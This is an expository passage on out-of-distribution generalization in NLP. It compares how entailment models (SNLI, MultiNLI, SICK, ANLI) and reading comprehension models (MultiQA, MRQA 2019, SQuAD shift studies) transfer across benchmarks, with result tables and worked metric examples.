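Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, repeated this direct-transfer test with six models. Two of them, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, encode each sentence separately with recurrent networks. ESIM and KIM, a version of ESIM that uses WordNet, match words across the two sentences. The other two models, ESIM with word vectors from the language model ELMo and the smaller version of BERT, use pretraining. In the table, "SNLI → SICK" means training on SNLI and testing on SICK. MultiNLI scores are for its matched development set.

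| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 54.3 | 47.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
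| BERT | 90.4 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 56.9 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when the test data came from a different dataset than the training data. KIM, which uses WordNet, had done far better than ESIM on the single-word test of Glockner and colleagues, but here its average drop was 25.5 points, close to ESIM's 27.0. WordNet helps when the whole test is about word relations, but it does little for the other differences between datasets.

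Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each score with the same model's score on the dataset it trained on. By this measure, BERT loses 14.9 points when it trains on SNLI and is tested on MultiNLI, but only 3.6 in the other direction, and they conclude that training on several genres helps. But SNLI is the easier test, as they acknowledge, so this measure favors any model that moves to it. Comparing two training sets on the same test avoids this problem. Training on the other dataset instead of the test's own lowers BERT's score by 10.0 points on SNLI and 8.5 on MultiNLI. The other five models lose about 20 to 22 points on SNLI and 16 to 18 on MultiNLI. Measured this way, MultiNLI's variety gives no advantage on SNLI.

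The same comparison shows that BERT loses only about half as much accuracy as the older models between SNLI and MultiNLI. The two datasets have nearly the same labelling rule, and individual workers matched the majority label about as often on MultiNLI (88.7%) as on SNLI (89.0%), although Williams and colleagues had worried that the same-event assumption wouldn't work for government reports. Most of the loss must therefore come from differences in the sentences and the writers' habits, which pretraining on a large body of text evidently helps with.

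On SICK, BERT is at most a few points better than a simple recurrent network, and it reaches only 59.1% when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together. Always guessing SICK's most frequent label would score about 57%, according to the majority baseline of Poliak and colleagues. Only two of the 18 SICK scores that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report, including those for the combined training set, are higher.

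A small random sample of errors suggests one reason. BERT labeled a pair of sentences a contradiction when one described a child running over fallen leaves and the other a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral, presumably because the sentences could describe two different children. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis infer that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to logical contradiction. But SICK doesn't seem to follow any one rule. In their sample, a cowboy and a cowgirl who each ride a horse around a barrel are neutral, while a blond child and a dark-haired child who each go down a slide are a contradiction. Assuming that paired sentences describe the same event would make both pairs contradictions, and without that assumption both would be neutral. A model could match both labels only by learning how SICK's annotators behaved.

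### Writers who try to fool a model

ANLI's labels mean much the same as MultiNLI's, but its writers have a different incentive. An SNLI worker can write that somebody is sleeping and move on to the next caption. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid a bonus for hypotheses that a current model got wrong and other people got right. Collecting an item worked as follows:

1. A writer sees a passage and a target label and writes a hypothesis to fit.
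2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed, and two other people check the label. If they disagree, a third decides.

In one item, a goose runs onto a rugby field, and the crowd chants its name as players escort it off. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral". The writer suspected that the word "believed" caused the error.

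After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and had writers attack it in the next round. From the second round on, the writers faced several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. The program picked one at random for each turn, so writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Model | Model's training data | Passages | New training pairs | Confirmed model errors |
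|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI, MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Also round 1 and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Also round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides, RTE texts | 100,459 | 8.6% |

On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell to 6.9% in the third round, so the models did become harder to fool.

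Paying people to disagree with a model also rewards wrong labels, because a good model will disagree with them, so the checking step is important. In rounds 2 and 3, the model disagreed with the writer on about 17% of the pairs, and the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors. The training sets also contain the hypotheses that the model got right, which nobody checked.

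### What a low ANLI score means

The BERT that writers faced in round 1 scores 0% on that round's test set because the set consists of its errors. Related models are affected less, but a RoBERTa with the same training data as the round 2 models still scores only 19.3% on the round 2 test, well below the 33% expected from guessing. During collection, though, the round 2 models agreed with the writers on about 83% of the hypotheses, nearly all of which were written to fool them. A test set made only of a model's errors therefore can't measure how often similar models fail.

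This selection can even reverse the ranking of two models. When both are trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa beats BERT by about four points on MultiNLI but does worse on round 2 (25.4% against 28.9%) and round 3 (22.1% against 28.8%). The writers in those rounds had been looking for RoBERTa's weaknesses.

The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each round and on the older datasets (for MultiNLI, the matched development set). In the rows marked "hypothesis only", the model never receives the passage.

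| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| ANLI | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| All of these and FEVER | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| ANLI, hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

Training on ANLI transfers to MultiNLI much better than the reverse. RoBERTa trained on about 163,000 ANLI pairs scores 86.3% on MultiNLI, roughly the same as BERT trained on the 943,000 pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI. The low scores on rounds 2 and 3 therefore don't mean that ANLI's labels are arbitrary or that models learn nothing about entailment from its training data.

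The cues that writers left in SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses don't help on ANLI, where a hypothesis-only model trained on those datasets scores at or slightly below chance. This is expected, because ANLI's test set includes only pairs that the model annotators were trying to fool got wrong. If the word "nobody" gave away a contradiction, that model would usually get the pair right, and the pair would be excluded.

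However, ANLI hypotheses also contain cues to the label. On rounds 2 and 3, a hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scores within two points of one that is also given the passage. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests are too hard for current models, and the good score on MultiNLI supports this conclusion. But hypothesis-only accuracy is still 42% to 51%, compared with 33% for guessing, which is a sizeable artifact for a dataset designed to avoid such cues.

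Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set to check whether models learn the habits of individual writers. They call the difference between scores on these writers' items and on the whole test negligible. Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa scores about the same on both (31.4% and 31.1%). After training on all the data, it scores 49.7% on the reserved writers' items and 53.7% overall, and BERT and XLNet also show gaps of three to five points. A small part of what models gain from ANLI may therefore be familiarity with its writers.

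### One model, seven tests

Researchers often use a single OOD test, such as HANS or ANLI, to check whether a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI generalizes. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether the result depends on which test is used. They fine-tuned models from two openly available families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI.

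Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The input was the premise, the word "Question:", the hypothesis and "Yes or No?". "Yes" meant entailment and "No" meant anything else, so the models could use their existing ability to predict words and did not need a new classifier. The table shows results for the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples, averaged over three runs. Each run used the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best in-distribution score.

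| Test | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MultiNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1 (in-distribution) | 98.0 (in-distribution) | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 | 89.0 (in-distribution) | 87.4 (in-distribution) |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
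| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |

After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scores 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. Whether the model appears to generalize well or not at all therefore depends on which dataset is used to test it. Which model looks better also depends on the dataset, since OPT is 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points behind on PAWS.

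Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral pairs to avoid inconsistencies between annotation policies, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Removing these pairs settles the Alabama question for SNLI and MultiNLI, but it also makes the task easier, since neutral is the label SNLI's annotators agreed on least.

The meaning of "No" still changes between the tests. In the SNLI and MultiNLI training examples, every "No" is a contradiction. SciTail has no contradictions, so every "No" there is a neutral pair. PAWS tests for paraphrase, and a sentence can entail another without paraphrasing it. OPT's failure on PAWS may therefore be partly due to the change in labelling rules. This change can't fully explain the failure, because OLMo2 learned from the same kind of examples and scored almost 70%.

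### Correlations after removing in-distribution accuracy

The tests could still agree in a weaker sense, with whatever helps on HANS also helping on PAWS. To check this, Boglioni and colleagues tested many checkpoints from each training run on all eight datasets. A simple correlation between two OOD tests would be misleading, because early checkpoints that have barely learned the task do badly on everything. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation that controls for in-distribution accuracy.

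Let sₜ be the in-distribution accuracy of checkpoint t and sₜᵈ its accuracy on OOD test d. A regression fᵈ, fitted over all the checkpoints, predicts the OOD accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy. The residual is the amount by which the checkpoint beats or misses this prediction:

eₜᵈ = sₜᵈ − fᵈ(sₜ)

The partial correlation of two tests is the ordinary correlation of their residuals over all checkpoints. Boglioni and colleagues mainly used a smooth curve for fᵈ, but a straight line gave similar results.

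The following five checkpoints are invented. The best-fitting line for test A is s − 20, and for test B it is 0.8s − 4.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 49 | 50 | −1 | 55 | 52 | +3 |
| 2 | 75 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 53 | 56 | −3 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| 4 | 85 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 65 | 64 | +1 |
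| 5 | 90 | 71 | 70 | +1 | 69 | 68 | +1 |

The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.87, so the tests seem to agree. But both mostly rise because in-distribution accuracy rises. For the residuals, the products of each row add up to −3 − 6 + 0 − 2 + 1 = −10, the squares add up to 10 for A and 24 for B, and the partial correlation is

−10 / √(10 × 24) ≈ −0.65

If a checkpoint does better on A than its in-distribution accuracy predicts, it tends to do worse than predicted on B. Choosing checkpoint 2 for its good result on A would give the worst score on B.

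In the real runs, Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the correlations between tests. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger with model size, and the results for SNLI and MultiNLI didn't clearly differ.

This is a problem for any paper that presents a gain on one OOD test as a gain in generalization. If in-distribution accuracy stays the same and the score on HANS goes up, the claim is that the model has learned something that will also help on other shifted data. That claim requires the residuals on HANS and on the other data to rise together. If even the direction of the relationship between them depends on the model, a gain on HANS is evidence only about HANS, and researchers have to run the other tests as well.

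The result is weaker as evidence that the tests are unrelated. OPT 30B stays near 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and when a model is mostly guessing, its residuals are mostly noise. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so a long series of them contains less information than its length suggests, and two slowly drifting scores can correlate by chance. Three runs per setting don't average much of this out. For example, the MultiNLI-trained OLMo2 32B varied by ±24.8 points on SNLI between runs.

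These results also come from fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. Training on several hundred thousand pairs, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, might produce more regular behaviour, or lead every model to rely on the same cues. Boglioni and colleagues tested only two model families and no model above 32 billion parameters. They also couldn't establish whether the pretraining data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets, though their mostly inconclusive checks suggest that the models hadn't memorized the tests outright.

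## Transfer between reading comprehension datasets

Reading comprehension datasets vary more in their input than entailment datasets, which share one form. The input ranges from single paragraphs in SQuAD to collections of search snippets in SearchQA. Talmor and Berant (2019) measured in *MULTIQA* how well a model trained on one reading comprehension dataset answers questions from another.

### Ten datasets and two models

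| Dataset | Questions | Passages | Source of the questions | Needs several facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 108,000 | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | No |
| NewsQA | 120,000 | CNN articles | Crowd workers | No |
| SearchQA | 140,000 | Google snippets | *Jeopardy!* | No |
| TriviaQA | 95,000 | Web snippets or Wikipedia | Trivia websites | No |
| HotpotQA | 113,000 | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | Yes |
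| DROP | 96,000 | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | Yes |
| WikiHop | 51,000 | Wikipedia | A database | Yes |
| CWQ | 35,000 | Web snippets | Crowd workers rephrasing database queries | Yes |
| ComQA | 11,000 | Google snippets | Users of the WikiAnswers site | No |
| CQ | 2,000 | Web snippets | Google queries | No |

Talmor and Berant used the first five as training sources and took exactly 75,000 examples from each, so dataset size can't explain the differences between them. They used TriviaQA as two sources, one with Google snippets and one with Wikipedia pages.

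Talmor and Berant trained DocQA, a recurrent network that extends BiDAF, and the smaller version of BERT, to which they added a layer that outputs the start and end of a span. Neither model can process all of SearchQA's snippets at once, so they cut the text into pieces of at most 400 tokens for DocQA and 512 for BERT, ran the model on each piece and kept the highest-scoring span. They used the same training procedure for every dataset.

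The table shows the BERT model's exact match scores on the five large datasets, including the Google version of TriviaQA. The diagonal shows scores for training and testing on the same dataset.

| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
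| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

Each model scores highest on a test set when it was trained on the same dataset. Talmor and Berant compared each of these scores with the best score from training on a different dataset and found an average relative drop of 31.5%. For BERT, this is about 14 points of exact match.

This figure is also optimistic, because picking the best source requires labeled target data. On SQuAD, the best other source is NewsQA, and training on it instead of SQuAD lowers the score by 17.6 points. The average over all five other sources, including the Wikipedia version of TriviaQA, is 42.0%, a loss of 36 points.

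Pretraining improves transfer, but unevenly. BERT's zero-shot scores, measured without any training on the target dataset, are on average 21.2% higher than DocQA's. When trained on NewsQA, BERT scores 60.4% on SQuAD, compared with 41.9% for DocQA. When trained on SQuAD, however, BERT scores 8.4% on SearchQA, slightly below DocQA's 9.5%. Talmor and Berant suggest that BERT performs best on text similar to its pretraining data, which included Wikipedia, and gains less on web snippets. Results on TriviaQA support this, because its versions pair the same questions with different passages. When both models are trained and tested on the same version, BERT beats DocQA by 8.5 points on Wikipedia pages but by only 1.8 on Google snippets.

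### Passages, questions and reasoning

Talmor and Berant attribute poor transfer to differences in the language of the passages, the language of the questions and the kind of reasoning the questions require. They conclude that performance drops further as these differences accumulate, though their data only partly separate the three.

The evidence is clearest for passages. TriviaQA's questions come with Google snippets, Bing snippets or Wikipedia pages, and Talmor and Berant trained and tested the BERT model on each.

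| Trained with | Google snippets | Bing snippets | Wikipedia pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 60.7 | 53.6 | 43.3 |
| Bing snippets | 57.2 | 53.1 | 39.9 |
| Wikipedia pages | 48.4 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| All three | 67.7 | 54.4 | 54.7 |

Training on snippets and testing on Wikipedia pages, or the reverse, lowers scores by 7 to 12 points, even though the questions come from the same collection. Switching between Google and Bing snippets makes little difference, and the model trained with Google snippets scores slightly higher on Bing snippets than the one trained with Bing snippets. The source of the passages can also matter more than the source of the questions. On TriviaQA with Google snippets, a model trained on SearchQA's *Jeopardy!* clues with Google snippets scores 53.2%, while one trained on TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia pages scores 48.4%.

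WikiHop provides the best evidence of how question language affects transfer. Like HotpotQA, it requires a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, but its questions are entity-relation pairs from a database rather than sentences. A BERT model trained on HotpotQA scores 10.2% on WikiHop, compared with 52.9% for one trained on WikiHop.

Question form may also explain why the SQuAD model in the large table gets 37.8% on TriviaQA but only 8.4% on SearchQA, although both consist of trivia with Google snippets. SearchQA's clues are statements. Dzendzik and colleagues quote "Australians call this animal a jumbuck or a monkey", to which the answer is sheep, and report that the most frequent first word is "this" in SearchQA, "which" in TriviaQA and "what" in SQuAD. A model trained only on SQuAD's questions has not been trained to identify what "this animal" refers to. That would fit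 the scores, but none of these studies tested the explanation by rewriting the clues as questions.

The effect of reasoning is the hardest to isolate. A typical HotpotQA question asks who formed the South Korean boy group whose debut album was *2014 SVS*, and answering it takes two passages, one that names the group and one that names the company behind it. HotpotQA is also the best training source for DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, but it yields only 9.1%. Even training on DROP itself yields only 17.9%, because most of DROP's answers aren't spans of the passage and both models can only output spans. The low scores therefore reflect the output format as much as the difficulty of the reasoning.

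### Measuring how close two datasets are

To summarize the whole matrix, Talmor and Berant defined a similarity between two datasets. Let P₁₂ be the exact match of the BERT model trained on dataset 1 and tested on dataset 2, and let P₁ and P₂ be the scores from training and testing on the same dataset. Then

F = P₁₂ / P₂ + P₂₁ / P₁

Each fraction is the share of the own-dataset score that survives the change of training data. If the two datasets came from the same process, F would be about 2. For SQuAD and NewsQA,

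F = 31.8 / 46.0 + 60.4 / 78.0 ≈ 0.69 + 0.77 ≈ 1.47

and for SQuAD and SearchQA,

F = 8.4 / 52.2 + 23.3 / 78.0 ≈ 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46

SearchQA and the Google version of TriviaQA are the closest pair of large datasets, with a score of 1.63. Talmor and Berant used the small datasets only for testing, so they doubled the one fraction available for these.

They then mapped the datasets, treating each as a point and each F as the strength of a spring that pulls two points together. A program moved the points until the forces balanced. On the map, the trivia datasets with web snippets are next to each other, with the other snippet datasets nearby. The datasets with Wikipedia passages are also near one another. SQuAD, NewsQA, HotpotQA and DROP, all written by crowd workers, are at the top, and WikiHop is far from all the other datasets.

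The map is consistent with the explanation based on passages and questions, but it doesn't separate their effects. Trivia questions nearly always come with web text, and crowd workers mostly wrote questions about Wikipedia, so either the passages or the questions could produce a cluster. Because F is a sum, it also hides differences between the two directions of transfer. SQuAD and HotpotQA have an F of 1.19, but training on HotpotQA preserves 70% of the SQuAD score, while training on SQuAD preserves 49% of the HotpotQA score.

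CQ breaks the measure. The BERT model trained on TriviaQA with Google snippets scores 35.4% on CQ, and the one trained on CQ scores 30.8%, so F is

2 × 35.4 / 30.8 ≈ 2.30

which would make CQ closer to TriviaQA than to itself. The reason is that CQ has only about 1,300 training examples, compared with 75,000 from TriviaQA. DocQA shows the same reversal, with 30.3% and 24.1%. An own-dataset score is a good reference point only if the dataset is large enough to train on. CQ's examples were still worth having, because the TriviaQA model rose from 35.4% to 40.0% after further training on them.

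### Training on several datasets

Mixing sources is an alternative when the best one isn't known in advance. Talmor and Berant trained a model on 15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets, for the same total of 75,000, and tested it on the small datasets. It scored only 3.7% lower on average than a model trained on the best single source. On ComQA, it scored 30.9%, compared with 28.6% for the best single source.

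Increasing the size of the mix from 37,000 to 375,000 examples improved zero-shot scores by 26% on average, though this gain is less impressive than the percentage suggests.

| Training examples | CQ | CWQ | ComQA | WikiHop | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | 30.9 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| 75,000 | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| 375,000 | 36.1 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| Trained on the target instead | 30.8 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 |

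DROP accounts for much of the average relative gain, since its score rose from 6.3% to 11.3%, a 79% increase. Scores on the other four datasets rose by 13% on average. In absolute terms, ten times the data added 3.4 points per dataset, and on WikiHop and ComQA it hardly narrowed the gap with a model trained on the target dataset.

A small amount of target data helps far more. In a second set of experiments, Talmor and Berant further trained models from one dataset on at most 15,000 examples from the target dataset. The next table shows BERT's exact match on SQuAD.

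| First trained on | Zero-shot | After further training on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 72.1 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA, Google | 36.3 | 69.9 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 70.2 |
| No other dataset | – | 70.1 |

The zero-shot scores differ by 37 points, but after further training they are within about two points of each other. Talmor and Berant conclude that models overfit to their training dataset and that a small amount of target data can overcome the problem. On WikiHop, further training raised the best zero-shot score of 12.6% to 50.5%, and they attribute the low initial score to the mismatch in question language rather than to the model.

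The last row of the table makes this less encouraging. BERT reaches 70.1% from the same SQuAD examples without training on an earlier reading dataset, so the SearchQA model's rise from 23.3% to 70.2% mostly shows that 15,000 examples are enough to learn SQuAD, not necessarily that they unlocked a skill the model already had. On WikiHop, BERT scores 52.9% without an earlier dataset, which is better than every model that had one. This is a good reason to use few examples, as Liu and colleagues did in their inoculation experiments on entailment, which used at most 1,000.

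Training first on another dataset improved the BERT model on 10 of 11 targets, by 7% on average, and DocQA on 8 of 11, by 21%. It also reduced the share of the 75,000 target examples that a model needed to get within 5% of its score with all of them, from 86% to 49%. When Talmor and Berant added examples from all five large datasets, 30% was enough.

Their final model, also called MultiQA, is the larger BERT trained on all 375,000 examples. It scored 53.9% on NewsQA's development set, compared with 51.5% for the same BERT trained only on NewsQA, and 60.7% on SearchQA, compared with 59.2%. Talmor and Berant's claim that it surpasses human performance on NewsQA holds for exact match (52.3% on the test set, against 46.5% for people) but not for F1 (67.4% against 69.4%).

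These comparisons use datasets from MultiQA's training mix, so they measure the benefit of extra data rather than transfer to new datasets. The only test with altered passages was Adversarial SQuAD, where MultiQA scored 66.7% and the single-dataset BERT scored 60.4%.

### The MRQA 2019 shared task

A contest the same year made training on a mix of datasets the standard condition and tested models on more unseen datasets. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest, which was part of the Machine Reading for Question Answering workshop. The organizers converted 18 datasets into one format. Teams could train on only six of them: the five large MultiQA datasets and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries answered from Wikipedia. Teams also received development examples from six more, and the organizers kept the identity of the last six secret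 until the end.

The twelve test datasets include questions about biomedical abstracts, school exams, children's stories and transcribed lectures. For one of them, DuoRC, workers wrote questions from a film's Wikipedia plot summary and a different group answered them from the IMDb summary, so the question and the passage describe the same events in different words.

| System | Six training datasets | Six announced datasets | Six secret datasets | All twelve unseen datasets |
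|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| BERT-large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT-base baseline | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

These are average F1 scores. Every system scored higher on the secret datasets than on the announced ones, probably because the secret ones were easier. The 11.6-point gap between D-Net's first and last columns also doesn't measure how much the change of dataset lowered its score, because some unseen datasets would be hard even for a model trained on them.

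Systems that did well on the training datasets generally did well on the unseen ones. D-Net, from Baidu, beat the baseline by 7.8 points on the training datasets and by 10.7 on the unseen ones. The three best systems all used XLNet, a stronger pretrained encoder than BERT, and D-Net combined it with a second encoder. D-Net's largest gain was on DROP, restricted here to questions whose answer is a span, where the score rose from 43.5% to 61.5%.

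Fisch and colleagues also tested whether the baseline trailed D-Net only because it lacked target data. They trained the baseline, BERT-large, further on the development examples of each announced dataset, usually about 1,500. Its average F1 rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six datasets, RelationExtraction. The questions in that dataset are generated from templates such as "Where was x educated at?", which a model can learn from few examples. D-Net's advantage on the other five seems to reflect a better model and not just better coverage of the target data.

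Apple's Delphi team found that models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA did relatively poorly on all the test sets, and that using fewer examples from these two datasets raised the overall score. The team also gained up to 1.5 points on the announced datasets by adding pieces of text that don't contain the answer to the training data. Long passages have to be split, so many of the pieces a model processes at test time don't contain the answer, but the baseline had trained only on pieces that did. A team from Hong Kong found that shuffling all six datasets together worked better than training on one dataset after another.

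### SQuAD's procedure with new text

MultiQA and the shared task show that scores fall when a model trained on one dataset is tested on another, but each pair of datasets differs in passages, questions, workers and length all at once. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed only the text. They built new test sets from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, using SQuAD's original data-generation code, instructions, worker qualifications and time limits, and matching its passage lengths. Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

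The new Wikipedia set answers a separate worry, that years of competition had tuned models to SQuAD's particular test set. Let L be a model's average loss, S the original test set drawn from distribution D, and S′ the new set drawn from D′. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set, the second is the effect of the new distribution, and the third is sampling error in the new set. When the new set also comes from Wikipedia, D and D′ should be nearly the same, so a large difference would point to tuning. Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on such a set and found an average drop of only 1.5 F1 points. Scores didn't drop more for the newer models, whose developers had the most opportunity to tune.

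Since that is ruled out, the other three sets measure the second bracket. The models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the *New York Times* set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The table gives F1 scores for three models and for people.

| | SQuAD test | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
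| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the same pipeline produced both. From Wikipedia to product reviews, human scores drop by 0.3 points, BERT's by 10.0 and BiDAF's by 20.3. The Amazon questions are therefore answerable, and the loss comes from the models. The human scores are from the paper's own authors, who had practised on 500 SQuAD questions with feedback. They are a much stronger baseline than crowd workers, but also the right comparison for models trained on SQuAD.

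Scores on the new sets follow SQuAD scores closely. On Amazon, a linear fit explains 89% of the variance between models and has a slope of 1.36, so a model that scores one point higher on SQuAD tends to score 1.36 points higher on Amazon. Better models therefore lose less, as the table also shows. A later, larger study, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), evaluated over 350 models on 16 datasets and similarly found that in many cases in-distribution performance alone determines the OOD score.

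It remains unclear why Reddit and Amazon are so much harder than the *New York Times*. Miller and colleagues hand-labeled 192 questions per set and found that about a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. But when they reweighted a model's SQuAD score for each question type by how common that type is in the new set, they predicted almost none of the drop. Answer types and differences in sentence structure explained only a small part of it. The models apparently do worse on questions of the same type when the surrounding text is informal.

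### Topic or procedure

The *New York Times* set and NewsQA both use news articles, but scores fall much further on NewsQA. BERT-large loses only about 2.1 F1 points on the *New York Times* set, which applies SQuAD's procedure to newspaper articles. In Talmor and Berant's experiments, the smaller BERT trained on SQuAD scores 78.0% on SQuAD and 31.8% on NewsQA, a difference of 46.2 points. The two experiments use different metrics and model sizes, but those can hardly explain a difference this large, and neither can the use of news articles.

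Training on SQuAD instead of NewsQA accounts for 14.2 of the 46.2 points. The other 32.0 points remain even when the model is trained on NewsQA, which gives 46.0%. They remain because NewsQA is harder or its answers are less consistent, and the human F1 of 69.4% suggests that both are true.

NewsQA differs from SQuAD in ways that could explain both parts. Its question writers saw only an article's headline and summary, and other workers then looked for the answer in the full text, so by design the questions share less wording with the article. The articles are also much longer, averaging 599 tokens in the shared task's version compared with 137 for SQuAD's paragraphs, which leaves more text in which to find a wrong answer.

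For news, the procedure matters far more than the topic, but on Reddit and Amazon the change in text alone lowers models' scores by 14 to 17 points. Not every kind of extra training helps. When Miller and colleagues tested models from the MRQA contest on their new test sets, one of them, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD. Many of the other MRQA models were no more robust than SQuAD models with the same SQuAD score, and all of them remained well below people.

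### Word overlap carries over

When a model scores well on a dataset it wasn't trained on, part of the score may come from a shortcut that works on both datasets. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on five datasets and tested each model on all five. Unlike Talmor and Berant, they included unanswerable questions, for which the model should give no answer. Their datasets included SQuAD 2.0, which adds about 50,000 such questions to the original, and QuAC, in which one worker questions another about a Wikipedia article. They then altered each dataset's test items and tested the model trained on that dataset. The table shows F1 scores.

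| Test set | Trained on it | Best other source | Sentences shuffled | Question removed | Question negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 53.5 | 70.5 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 48.7 | 64.5 | 32.7 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 21.6 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 16.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 41.1 | 48.2 | 13.4 | 52.3 |

The best other source gives a score 30% lower on average, very close to the 31.5% in MultiQA despite the different datasets and metric.

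Unanswerable questions inflate some of these scores. On SQuAD 2.0, the models trained on other datasets score between 39.4% and 53.5%, and the SQuAD model scores 49.5% without any question as input, largely by giving no answer. An F1 around 50% on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore weak evidence of comprehension in a model trained on another dataset.

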